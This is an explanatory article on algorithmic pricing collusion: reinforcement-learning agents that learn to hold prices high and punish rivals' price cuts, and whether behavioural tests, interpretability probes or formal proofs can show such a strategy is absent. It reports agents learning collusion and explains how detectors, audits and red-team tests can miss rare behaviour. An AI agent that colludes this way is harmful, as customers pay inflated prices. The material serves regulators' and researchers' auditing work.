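# Can interpretability prove that a trained agent has no coordination strategy?

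## Pricing agents that learn to charge high prices

A pricing agent is a program that sets a firm's prices and adjusts them as data on sales and rivals' prices come in. Older pricing agents followed rules that people had written. Newer ones can use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one (here, the firm's profit) and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned the highest rewards. In simulated markets, such agents often learn to charge more than they would under competition, although nobody instructs them to and they can communicate only through their prices.

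Pricing agents that learn to charge high prices pose a problem for competition law. US law has targeted secret deals between sellers for well over a century, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* recounts, but two programs that learn separately never make a deal. The agents also pose a technical problem, because an agent that charges high prices may have learned to coordinate with its rival, for instance by answering every price cut with a cut of its own, or may have arrived at high prices some other way. Telling these apart requires examining the agent, and it is harder to show that the agent has not learned to coordinate than to show that it has.

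### A pricing game between two firms

Economists study pricing agents in a repeated game between two firms that sell similar products. In each round, both firms choose a price at the same time, customers buy, and each firm collects its profit. Both prices are known when the next round starts. A lower price attracts customers but earns less on each sale.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the version of this game that later work has taken as its standard. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and firm 1 sells the quantity

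q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Economists call this logit demand. A firm that undercuts its rival wins many of the rival's customers, though never all of them.

The Nash price and the monopoly price serve as benchmarks. At the Nash price, neither firm can gain by changing only its own price in a single round. Any higher price is supracompetitive. The monopoly price maximises the two firms' joint profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and put the Nash price at about 1.473 and the monopoly price at about 1.925. The demand formula then gives each firm a profit of roughly 0.22 per round at the Nash price and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

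The monopoly price is much better for both firms than the Nash price, but each can earn even more by undercutting the other. Against a rival charging the monopoly price of 1.925, a firm earns most by dropping its price to about 1.66, which raises its own profit to 0.41 and lowers the rival's to 0.20. The rival has the same incentive, and a series of such cuts takes both back to the Nash price.

Repeated play can remove the incentive to cut prices. Suppose the rival responds to any cut by charging the Nash price for ever. A firm that cuts from the monopoly price then gains about 0.07 once and loses about 0.11 in every later round, so a firm that gives enough weight to future profits keeps its price unchanged. This kind of rule is a reward-punishment scheme, which keeps prices high by punishing departures from the agreed path with losses large enough to make them unprofitable. The punishment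 need not last for ever, and if the scheme works, it may never happen.

Researchers often report how high prices have gone with a collusion index, which places the average price on a scale between the two benchmarks:

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price).

An index of 0 means competitive pricing and 1 means full monopoly pricing. In this market an average price of 1.70 gives an index of about 0.5.

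### How a Q-learning agent sets its price

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Calvano and colleagues' agents learned their policies by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Tabular Q-learning stores these estimates in a table with one row for each situation (a "state") and one column for each action.

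The actions are 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last round, so an agent remembers only one round. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 states, and with 15 actions in each, the table has only 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

After each round the agent updates a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

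new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value available in the next state).

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the study's main experiment, sets how far one round's experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor δ, 0.95, sets how much later profit counts relative to profit today. The last term includes the consequences of a price cut in its estimated value, so if cutting tends to lead to states where little profit is available, the estimate for cutting falls.

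In each round the agent chooses a price at random with some probability, so that it learns about prices other than the one with the highest current estimate. That probability shrinks as exp(−βt), where t counts the rounds. With the study's β of 0.000004, an agent still prices at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, and less than 2 percent of the time after a million. By the end, the agent uses a fixed lookup table, in which it finds the row for last round's prices and charges the price with the highest value. Researchers call this a frozen policy when they test it with learning and random exploration switched off.

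No theorem guarantees that two such agents will converge. Q-learning has been proven to converge for a single agent in a stable environment, but here each agent's environment contains another agent that is also learning. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran the game and checked afterwards whether the agents had converged.

### What Calvano and colleagues found

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this condition, typically after several hundred thousand rounds or more.

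Prices almost always finished above the Nash price and rarely reached the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues measured profits, which were on average 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so this measure is higher than the price-based collusion index for the same behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and found an average collusion index of 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

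Agents might charge high prices simply because they have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues tested this possibility because an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak had found that agents restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and no regard for the future. Such agents cannot usefully punish one another. When Calvano and colleagues removed their own agents' memory, the agents made only modest gains over competitive profit. Lowering the discount factor also shrank the gain, from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 of those 16 percentage points. The gain rose slightly at still lower values, which they attributed to a side effect on the speed of learning. They also calculated the best possible reply to each trained agent. In about half of the sessions, both agents were already playing a best reply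 along the path they had settled on, and on average they gave up only 0.2 percent of the available payoff.

In the study's best-known part, the impulse-response test, Calvano and colleagues took a pair of trained agents and forced one to undercut the other for a single round, at the price that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. The rival kept following its learned policy, and the forced agent returned to its own in the next round.

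When one agent was forced to undercut, its rival cut its own price in response. Where both agents had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival lowered its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, largely regardless of the size of the forced cut. The agent that had been forced to undercut also priced low in that round. Both then raised their prices, in most cases returning to their old levels within five to seven rounds. The episode cost the undercutting agent 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and across the sessions the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

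Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, based on more than the shape of the curve. The price cut was unprofitable, as a reward-punishment scheme requires. After a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices further before recovering, which a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not obviously do. The undercutting agent lowered its price as soon as it regained control, even though its rival's last price was still high, as though its policy already accounted for retaliation. Across different settings of the learning parameters, harsher responses were correlated with higher profits (0.76). The pattern has held up in replication, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who reproduced the drop and return, dispute that a punishment rule produces it.

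Even in the original study, the agents sometimes kept prices high without effectively punishing undercutting. They still captured 64 percent of the extra profit with three firms in the market and 56 percent with four, and punishments in those markets tended to be harsher. But when one firm entered and left the market at random, the agents responded only mildly to undercutting, and a sizable share of price cuts were profitable. Profits fell but stayed well above the competitive level.

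Quanta Magazine describes a proof by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues that high prices can persist when one of two sellers ignores its rival and sets its prices at random, using fixed probabilities. The other seller uses a learning algorithm that could not have earned more by consistently swapping any one price for another. Neither seller gains by changing its method. Because the first seller never reacts to its rival, the high prices cannot depend on it threatening the other. A high price by itself is therefore weak evidence of a coordination strategy.

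Tabular Q-learning is also too slow to be much of a concern for regulators on its own, since a million rounds of hourly pricing would take more than a century. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, attributes the delay to the table, because the agent revises one cell at a time, must visit every cell repeatedly, and cannot learn to collude with a rival that is still pricing at random. Frick replaced the table with neural networks, which adjust their estimates for neighbouring prices together. Two such agents in the same kind of market could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, or some six years of hourly pricing. In 36 percent of the simulated cases, learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Where high prices held without punishment, the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so neither agent had much incentive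 to make them.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is indirect. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly where only one station had. That fits learned coordination, but the evidence comes from market outcomes, and the researchers did not examine the programs.

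### Examining an agent from outside and from inside

Calvano and colleagues pointed out that a competition authority that suspects collusion could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which was never possible with human managers.

A behavioural test uses only an agent's inputs and outputs, including its responses to situations that the tester forces on it. The impulse-response test is an example, because it uses only the prices the agent is given and the prices it sets in response. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal components produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction, in which behavioural work treats the model as a black box and observes it on a finite set of test inputs, while mechanistic work examines the computation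 itself.

That second approach examines a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A neural pricing agent takes in recent prices, passes them through layers of arithmetic whose settings it learned in training, and outputs a new price. Researchers can inspect every activation along the way, which is a large advantage over studying a human brain, but the activations aren't labeled, and a single number is often part of several unrelated computations.

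A common tool for interpreting a network's activations is the probe, a small classifier trained on them to detect a property. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. To build one for a pricing agent, a researcher could run the agent through many situations, mark those in which the rival has just undercut it, and train the probe to distinguish the activations in those situations from the rest. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations and check whether it passes a threshold.

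A successful probe would show only that the information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a network can carry information that its later computations never use. This matters especially for a pricing agent because the rival's last price is one of its inputs, so traces of an undercut will probably appear in the activations whether or not the agent punishes the rival. A failed probe also proves little, since it may be too simple to detect the information. To learn whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the price changes.

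Barez and colleagues remark that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and they count verifying its absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis. They also concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, which is a serious problem when the aim is to show that something is absent. The tabular agent seems to be an exception to the first remark, because it has only 225 states and a tester can try them all. Calvano and colleagues knew what their agents would do in every state, but they still found the strategies hard to describe, and researchers still disagree about whether the strategies include punishment. Testers can't try every state of a neural-network agent that faces a continuous range of prices. If such an agent charges high prices, what evidence, from outside the agent or inside it, could show that no coordination strategy lies behind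 them?

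## What counts as a coordination strategy

A coordination strategy is a learned rule by which an agent responds to others' behaviour, or conveys information to them, to sustain a joint outcome that is better for the agents than competition. For example, an agent might punish a rival for undercutting it, or signal that it is willing to raise prices. An examiner must rule out both kinds of rule to clear an agent. These rules can produce high prices, but high prices can also arise without them.

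Some researchers define collusion by the outcome alone. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) applies the term whenever independent algorithms reach prices above the Nash equilibrium. This definition is easy to apply in a simulation, and it covers everything that costs customers extra money. But it would make prices enough to determine whether an agent colludes, so nobody would need to look inside the agent.

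Responding to a rival's price is not enough to count either, because a purely competitive agent does that too. In the market that Calvano and colleagues built in 2020, a firm that cares only about the current round earns the most by charging about 1.61 when its rival charges 1.78, and about 1.53 when its rival charges 1.60. So it cuts its price when its rival does, and its new price is close to the 1.54 that the trained agents charged after a forced undercut. But before the undercut, the trained agents matched each other's price of 1.78, which a competitive firm would not have done because charging 1.61 earned more. An agent with a punishment rule passes up that profitable cut only while its rival does the same.

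### Punishing price cuts

The theory of reward-punishment schemes is much older than pricing algorithms. In what economists call a trigger strategy, a firm threatens to answer any price cut by charging the Nash price forever. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit the idea to the economist James Friedman. The threat works only if the discount factor is high enough, and the minimum for the 2020 market can be calculated from its profits.

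A firm that keeps to the monopoly price in Calvano's market earns 0.3375 in every round. With a discount factor of δ, that stream of profit is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ). If the firm undercuts, it earns at most 0.4117 once and the Nash profit of 0.2229 from then on. Keeping the price up is at least as profitable when

0.3375/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

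At the 2020 study's discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price up is worth 6.75 and undercutting is worth 4.65, so the threat is far stronger than it needs to be. A single round at the Nash price would be enough to deter undercutting, because the undercutting firm would lose 0.1146 one round later, which outweighs its gain of 0.0742 whenever δ is above about 0.65. An examiner who looks only for long price wars could miss an effective punishment.

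A threat also has to be credible, since a price war hurts the firm that starts it. Friedman's threat is credible because neither firm can gain by charging a different price once both expect the Nash price. Dilip Abreu generalised this to penal codes, in which any departure from the plan, including refusing to punish, restarts the punishment. This makes harsher punishments possible, with prices below the Nash level for a time, because a firm that refuses to take part will face punishment itself.

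Edward Green and Robert Porter studied firms that cannot observe their rivals directly and must infer their behavior from a noisy market price. A low price may be due to a rival's cheating or to weak demand. The firms start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, so they sometimes punish when nobody has cheated. An agent may therefore have a punishment scheme even if it also punishes after harmless events. The test for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is whether the rule responds to departures from a set path and whether that response makes departing unprofitable.

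### Signalling

Punishment can keep prices high, but a firm must raise them first. Suppose both firms are charging the Nash price and one raises its price to the monopoly level. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) puts that firm's profit for the round at 0.118, about 0.105 less than it was earning before. If the rival follows in the next round and both stay there, each earns about 0.115 more per round than it did at the Nash price, so the first firm makes up its loss in the first of those rounds.

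An agent that signals with a high price needs its rival to treat that price as an invitation to coordinate, even though the rival's most profitable immediate reply is to undercut it. A price rise therefore counts as signalling only if the rival learns something from it about what the agent will do next and prices differently as a result. Signalling is harder to measure than punishment because the rival sees every price and most prices are not signals.

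Agents can also establish coordination entirely during training. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated airlines that sell a fixed number of seats before a departure date, then start again with a new flight. They found evidence of two kinds of collusion: some agents raise prices gradually during one selling period, each move prompting the next, while others have learned over many periods to charge high prices from the first day. The second kind of agent sends no signal during the sale, so an examiner who saw only the finished policy would find no negotiation in it.

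### High prices with no threat behind them

Two agents can keep cooperating because their learning errors coincide. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) demonstrated this with Q-learning agents that have no memory of past moves. Each agent stores just two numbers, its estimates of what cooperating and defecting are worth.

The agents play a game in which each has two dollars and can either keep them or invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g at 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends up with $1.80 and the other player with $3.80. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does, yet the simulated agents invest most of the time.

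While both agents invest, each occasionally keeps its money as a random experiment and gets $3.80. Eventually one agent's estimate for keeping overtakes its estimate for investing, and it switches. The other soon switches too, and both get only $2. Their estimates for keeping then fall quickly, because they update them in almost every round. Their estimates for investing hardly change, because they rarely invest, so these still reflect the time when both were investing. Before long, investing looks better again and both return to it.

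Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. An agent with no memory cannot respond to a particular move by its rival, although the coupling can look like retaliation from outside because an agent that switches to keeping its money soon earns less. Once learning stops, the memoryless agent's policy is a single fixed action, so an examiner would find no rule for retaliation in it.

The effect depends on how the agents learn. In a simplified version where both agents start with the same estimates, the cooperative state exists only if the share of rounds in which they choose at random is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is two thirds when g is 1.8. Agents that update all their estimates at the same speed do not get trapped in this state.

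High prices do not require errors either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which prices are high without threats or a failure to maximise profit. Economists have generally held that high prices require one or the other. The case, which Quanta Magazine describes, pairs a learning algorithm with a seller that sets prices at random. In the main model, the two sell the same product, and the one with the lower price wins the whole market. The monopoly price is 1, and competition would push prices down almost to zero.

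Suppose the random seller draws evenly from all prices between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. Customers buy from the random seller when its price is below 1/2 and from the learner otherwise, so they pay 3/8 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated numerically that the best distribution for the random seller gives an average price of about 0.74, with each seller earning half of that.

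Neither seller has a reason to switch algorithms. The learner has no swap regret, meaning it can't gain by swapping one price for another, so it is already making its best reply to the prices it faces. The random seller could undercut the learner, but the learner would then lower its own price in response.

The learner lowers its price only because a lower price has become more profitable, as any competitive firm would, so its ability to adapt does not work as a threat. It never passes up a profitable cut, and the random seller passes up cuts regardless of what its rival does. Neither seller passes up cuts on the condition that the other does too, so neither has a punishment rule.

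*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes instead that a regulator check both sellers for swap regret. If both have almost none, prices cannot stay above the competitive level. The learner passes this check, but the random seller fails badly. With 100 possible prices, the learner settles at about 0.98. Against those prices, the random seller earned about 0.37 a round, when it could have earned 0.97 by always charging 0.97. The audit would catch the high prices, but it would flag the seller that never responds to anybody, so failing it does not show that an agent has a coordination strategy.

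### Genuine and spurious collusion

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) responded to results like Banchio and Mantegazza's by separating genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if the agents keep their prices up because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if they are merely missing chances to earn more.

To tell these apart, Calvano and colleagues made punishment impossible and checked whether prices stayed high. They either removed the agents' memory or set the discount factor close to zero so that future losses did not matter. The agents sold identical products, which cost 1 to make, to customers willing to pay up to 2.

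The outcome depended on how the agents explored. Some agents started with unrealistically high profit estimates for every price, so they tried each price in turn until their estimates fell to realistic levels. These agents settled on high prices even without memory or patience, so those high prices must be spurious evidence of coordination. Other agents explored at random, as in the 2020 study. Without memory, they almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. With memory, they set competitive prices when the discount factor was low and higher prices as it increased, eventually earning more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit.

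This is good evidence that random exploration alone does not produce high prices in this market. It is weaker evidence about any particular agent, because memory and patience could raise prices in more than one way. Calvano and colleagues also relied on the impulse-response test, which den Boer and colleagues had already challenged.

den Boer and colleagues reduced the 2020 market to two prices, Nash and monopoly. An agent that remembers one round then faces only four situations, which allows 16 strategies per agent and 256 pairs, few enough to check every one. With patient agents and little exploration, three pairs are in equilibrium, meaning that each strategy is a best reply to the other:

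- Both agents always charge the Nash price.
- Both use Friedman's trigger strategy.
- Both use "win-stay, lose-shift", charging the monopoly price if they charged the same price in the last round and the Nash price if they did not.

Only the trigger strategy and win-stay, lose-shift contain a punishment. In 1,000 simulated runs, 41 percent ended with both agents using win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4 percent with both using the trigger strategy. About 53 percent ended in pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both agents were charging the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time, so much of the high pricing came from something other than a collusive equilibrium. A high collusion index doesn't show what caused the high prices either, because an agent that always charges the monopoly price would score 1 against a copy of itself even though it has no way to punish the other agent.

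They also constructed a pair that passes the impulse-response test without being in equilibrium. The two firms, A and B, both charge the monopoly price after any round in which their prices matched. If A undercuts B, both charge the Nash price for one round and then return to the monopoly price. If B undercuts A, both return to the monopoly price immediately.

Forcing A to undercut produces what looks like a textbook punishment. B's price drops, both prices recover, and A loses money overall if its discount factor is above 0.27. But A does not respond when B undercuts, so B could undercut in every round and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.338. den Boer and colleagues conclude that a drop and recovery cannot establish that a collusive equilibrium supports the high price. They are right, but forcing B to undercut would have shown that this pair was not in such an equilibrium.

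Their other main objection is that a firm is free to use a different algorithm, even if two Q-learning agents reach an equilibrium with each other. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a standard algorithm that shifts towards prices that have earned well and does not use the rival's past prices. They scored each on discounted profit, with 0 for Nash pricing and 1 for monopoly pricing. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a Q-learning agent scored 0.49 against another Q-learning agent. Against Exp3, it scored only 0.26 while Exp3 scored 0.62, so a firm whose rival used Q-learning would do better to choose Exp3.

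den Boer and colleagues therefore want any claim of algorithmic collusion to meet five conditions. Demand should be random, and the firms should not know how it depends on price. Researchers should measure the gain in the profit that firms actually care about, including profit lost during learning. The firms should not have to start their algorithms in step. And the algorithm should perform well against reasonable competitive algorithms as well as against its own kind. An algorithm that met the last condition would probably need one part that colludes, another that competes and a switch that decides between them.

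These conditions are sensible for predicting whether firms would adopt such an algorithm, but they are too strict to use for concluding that an agent has no coordination strategy. An agent that would lose to Exp3 can still punish the rival it actually faces, and customers would still pay the higher price.

### One agent or a pair

Firms A and B also show why it matters whose strategy is examined. They charge the same price in every undisturbed round, but only B has a punishment rule. B's rule makes every departure by A unprofitable, while A's rule does nothing to deter B. In the terms of the 2023 paper, A's high price is genuine because A would not profit by cutting it, and B's is spurious because B would. An examiner who tested the pair as a unit would have to give both firms the same verdict.

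Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that coordination in the 2020 market is a convention that a pair of agents keeps and that neither agent has alone. When they matched frozen agents from different training runs, coordination fell by 80 percent. This shows that the agents learned no general way to collude, but a rule that works with only one partner can still be part of one agent's policy. B's rule would be in B's table even if A were not in the market. An examiner can therefore find the rule by examining B alone, but has to know A to judge whether the rule keeps prices high.

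*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) attributes collusion to the people who configure the agents. The paper treats the choice of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor as a game between two designers, each with 1,000 possible settings, and simulates all million combinations. When each designer chose the best settings against the other's, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive pricing required settings that the designers would have had to choose jointly. This result does not carry over directly to agents that firms train in advance and then freeze, because the simulated agents never stop exploring and their designers care about profit earned during learning. But if the paper is right, the decisive evidence may be in the designers' correspondence, and examining the agents would not reveal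 it.

An agent can have a coordination strategy without anyone intending the result. Den Boer and colleagues point out that a well-meaning programmer and a dishonest one could write the same Q-learning program, and that "autonomous" describes how people see an algorithm, not a property of the algorithm. The words "so as to" in the definition therefore refer to what the rule does. If an agent passes up profitable price cuts as long as its rival does too, and responds to a cut in a way that leaves the rival worse off, the rule helps to sustain the high price, even if nothing in the agent represents that purpose. Intent may still matter in court, where the legal test is whether there was an agreement.

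### Agents that pass one definition and fail another

The trained agents in the 2020 market are hard to classify. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-round undercut loses money in 92 percent of pairs. They then calculated each agent's most profitable plan against its frozen partner, with no limit on how often it could depart, and found that the plan would raise discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Most of these agents therefore have a punishment scheme if it only has to deter a one-round undercut, but almost none do if it has to deter every possible departure. The weaker requirement suits an examiner trying to rule out coordination, because a punishment that deters only simple cuts can still keep prices high if the rival is unlikely to try anything else.

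The airline market that Friedrich and colleagues study raises a different difficulty. Nobody can punish a price cut made on the last day of sales, so a rational airline would charge the Nash price that day. Both airlines can foresee this, so a threat made the day before is not credible either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. In theory, no punishment scheme can survive in such a market. Yet when Friedrich and colleagues trained neural-network agents with two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DQN, the agents learned to charge high prices and punish undercutting under both methods. The researchers attribute this to long selling periods and imperfect learning. An examiner who counted only credible threats as punishment would clear these agents without testing them, even though customers would still pay higher prices.

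## What it would take to prove that a strategy is absent

One clear example can be enough to show that an agent has a coordination strategy. For instance, an examiner might see the agent and its rival both pass up profitable price cuts, and then see the agent punish the rival for making one. To show that the agent has no such strategy, the examiner has to know what it would do after every price history, against every rival and in every market condition that the claim covers.

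A few sensible tests can easily miss a strategy. In the pair that den Boer and colleagues constructed, only firm B punishes undercutting, so an examiner who forced only B to undercut would see no punishment and might conclude that the pair has no coordination strategy. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with an agent's memory. With two firms and 15 prices, there are 225 possible histories for an agent that remembers one round, 50,625 for one that remembers two, and about 577 billion for one that remembers five.

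### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a strategy is absent comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- A search that found nothing. The examiner tried some situations, or looked through some of a network's activations, and saw no strategy.
- A statistical bound. The examiner drew situations at random from a stated set and can put a ceiling on how often the strategy appears in that set.
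- An exhaustive check. The examiner tested every situation that a finite policy can face.
- A formal proof. The examiner derived from the agent's code or weights that it cannot break a precisely stated rule, for any input in a stated range, even a range too large to test case by case.

A failed search is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more thorough. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

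Researchers can check one policy exhaustively even when there are too many possible policies to check them all. Den Boer and colleagues could check every pair of strategies because they allowed only two prices. With 15 prices, a single agent has 15²²⁵ possible policies, a number with 265 digits, but each policy has only 225 rows to read.

Reading every row settles the question only if the examiner knows what to look for. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes that an auditor query firms' frozen policies and build a graph of the strategies. In its results, some features of the graph, such as the number of links into the state where play settles, correlate strongly with a profit-based collusion index. These features could help a regulator decide which agents to examine first, but they can't clear an agent, because high profits and punishment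 do not always occur together.

A formal proof needs a specification, which is a written rule that the algorithm must be proved to satisfy. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* lists an option in which regulators could publish specifications that exclude collusive properties and prohibit any algorithm whose seller cannot supply a proof. The proof would be short for a frozen policy that receives no information about its rivals, because such a policy cannot respond to them. But the proof has to cover indirect information too, since an agent that sees only its own sales can still infer that a rival has cut its price. Proofs about neural networks are much harder, and even a valid proof does not show that the specification captured everything that matters.

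### How much a negative finding should change the odds

For most agents an examiner will have only a detector that found nothing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the strategy is there anyway. It needs three numbers: the probability before the test (the prior), the detector's recall, which is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. Then

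If a search finds no coordination strategy, the probability that the agent has one anyway is prior × (1 − recall) / [prior × (1 − recall) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]. The prior is the probability, before the search, that the agent has a strategy. Recall is the probability that the search finds a strategy if there is one, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a strategy if there is none.

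Suppose that 20 percent of agents have a coordination strategy, and that the detector has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Of 1,000 agents, 200 have the strategy and the detector misses 20 of them. It correctly passes 792 of the other 800. So 20 of the 812 agents that pass have the strategy, or about 2.5 percent. The result gets worse quickly as recall falls:

| Recall | Probability that a strategy remains |
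|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 16.8% |
| 1% | 20.0% |

At 1 percent recall, the detector flags agents with and without a coordination strategy equally often, so its result doesn't change the odds that an agent has one. High recall doesn't help either if the false-alarm rate is nearly as high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. If a test provokes harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, finding none divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the rate for safe models is 85 percent instead, finding none divides the odds by only 1.5.

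A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the 2.5 percent to about 0.25 percent if its misses were independent of the first detector's. If both miss the same strategies, the figure stays at 2.5 percent. Kaur warns that testers can easily overcount their trials, because a hundred probes from one expert, each designed in light of the last, count as a single trial.

The prior is also open to dispute. For the Q-learning agents in the 2020 market, it could be high or close to zero, depending on whether a punishment has to deter only a one-round undercut or every possible departure. If the prior is 90 percent, a negative finding from the same good detector still leaves a 48 percent chance that the strategy is present.

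### The rule of three

If a strategy appeared in 1 percent of trials, the chance of never seeing it in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. An examiner who sees nothing in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent. For an event that never happens in n trials, statisticians put the upper bound at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without an occurrence are enough to bound the rate at 1 percent, but that bounding it at 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

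The bound doesn't use prior knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should state what they already know as a prior, because priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates. For example, after 300 clean trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.33 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that.

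The trials also have to be independent. Kaur notes that test prompts often come in families with similar wording, and that with 25 prompts per family, even a correlation of 0.1 within families reduces the effective sample size to about 29 percent of the number of prompts. The problem can be much worse in pricing data. Once two frozen agents settle on a fixed price, they repeat the same round, so 300 rounds contain no more information than one.

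A more basic difficulty is that the rule only bounds how often a strategy appears in the situations the examiner sampled. Ordinary play may never include the undercut that would set off a punishment. After a million rounds with no undercut and no punishment, an examiner could correctly report that punishment occurs in fewer than 3 rounds per million, but the threat of it could still be keeping the price up. Kaur argues more generally that if the harmful behaviour occurs only in situations that the tests almost never include, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often it will occur in use.

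Examiners can respond by forcing the rare situation. They could list many possible undercuts, varying the size, the preceding prices and the state of demand, and test 300 chosen at random. If none provoked punishment, they could conclude that at most about 1 percent of the listed undercuts would. But tests of single undercuts would miss a rule that requires two in a row, and the remaining 1 percent might include the cuts a rival would want to make.

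Researchers have tried to estimate rare behaviour in language models without waiting for it to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) observes that plain sampling cannot do this, because it almost always returns zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and a rare market situation would break that assumption.

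Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, searched a network's activations instead of its inputs. They split a rare event into a chain of more common steps, estimated the probability of each step given the one before, and multiplied these probabilities. This let them estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in models of one to four layers, where searches through input text often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. Their target was a single output word, whereas a punishment is a pattern of prices over several rounds, so an examiner would have to adapt the method for a pricing agent.

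### Positive controls

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed 90 percent recall. To measure recall, an examiner needs positive controls, which are cases known to contain the strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two such agents by hand, using the same 225-row table as their trained agents. The first punishes its rival by charging the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The second starts punishing under the same condition but never returns to the high price, because it uses its own last price to track whether it is already punishing. When a scripted rival undercut them for five rounds, the first agent punished for five rounds and the second continued indefinitely. A table of this size can therefore hold a punishment rule, so its size can't explain why a trained agent lacks one.

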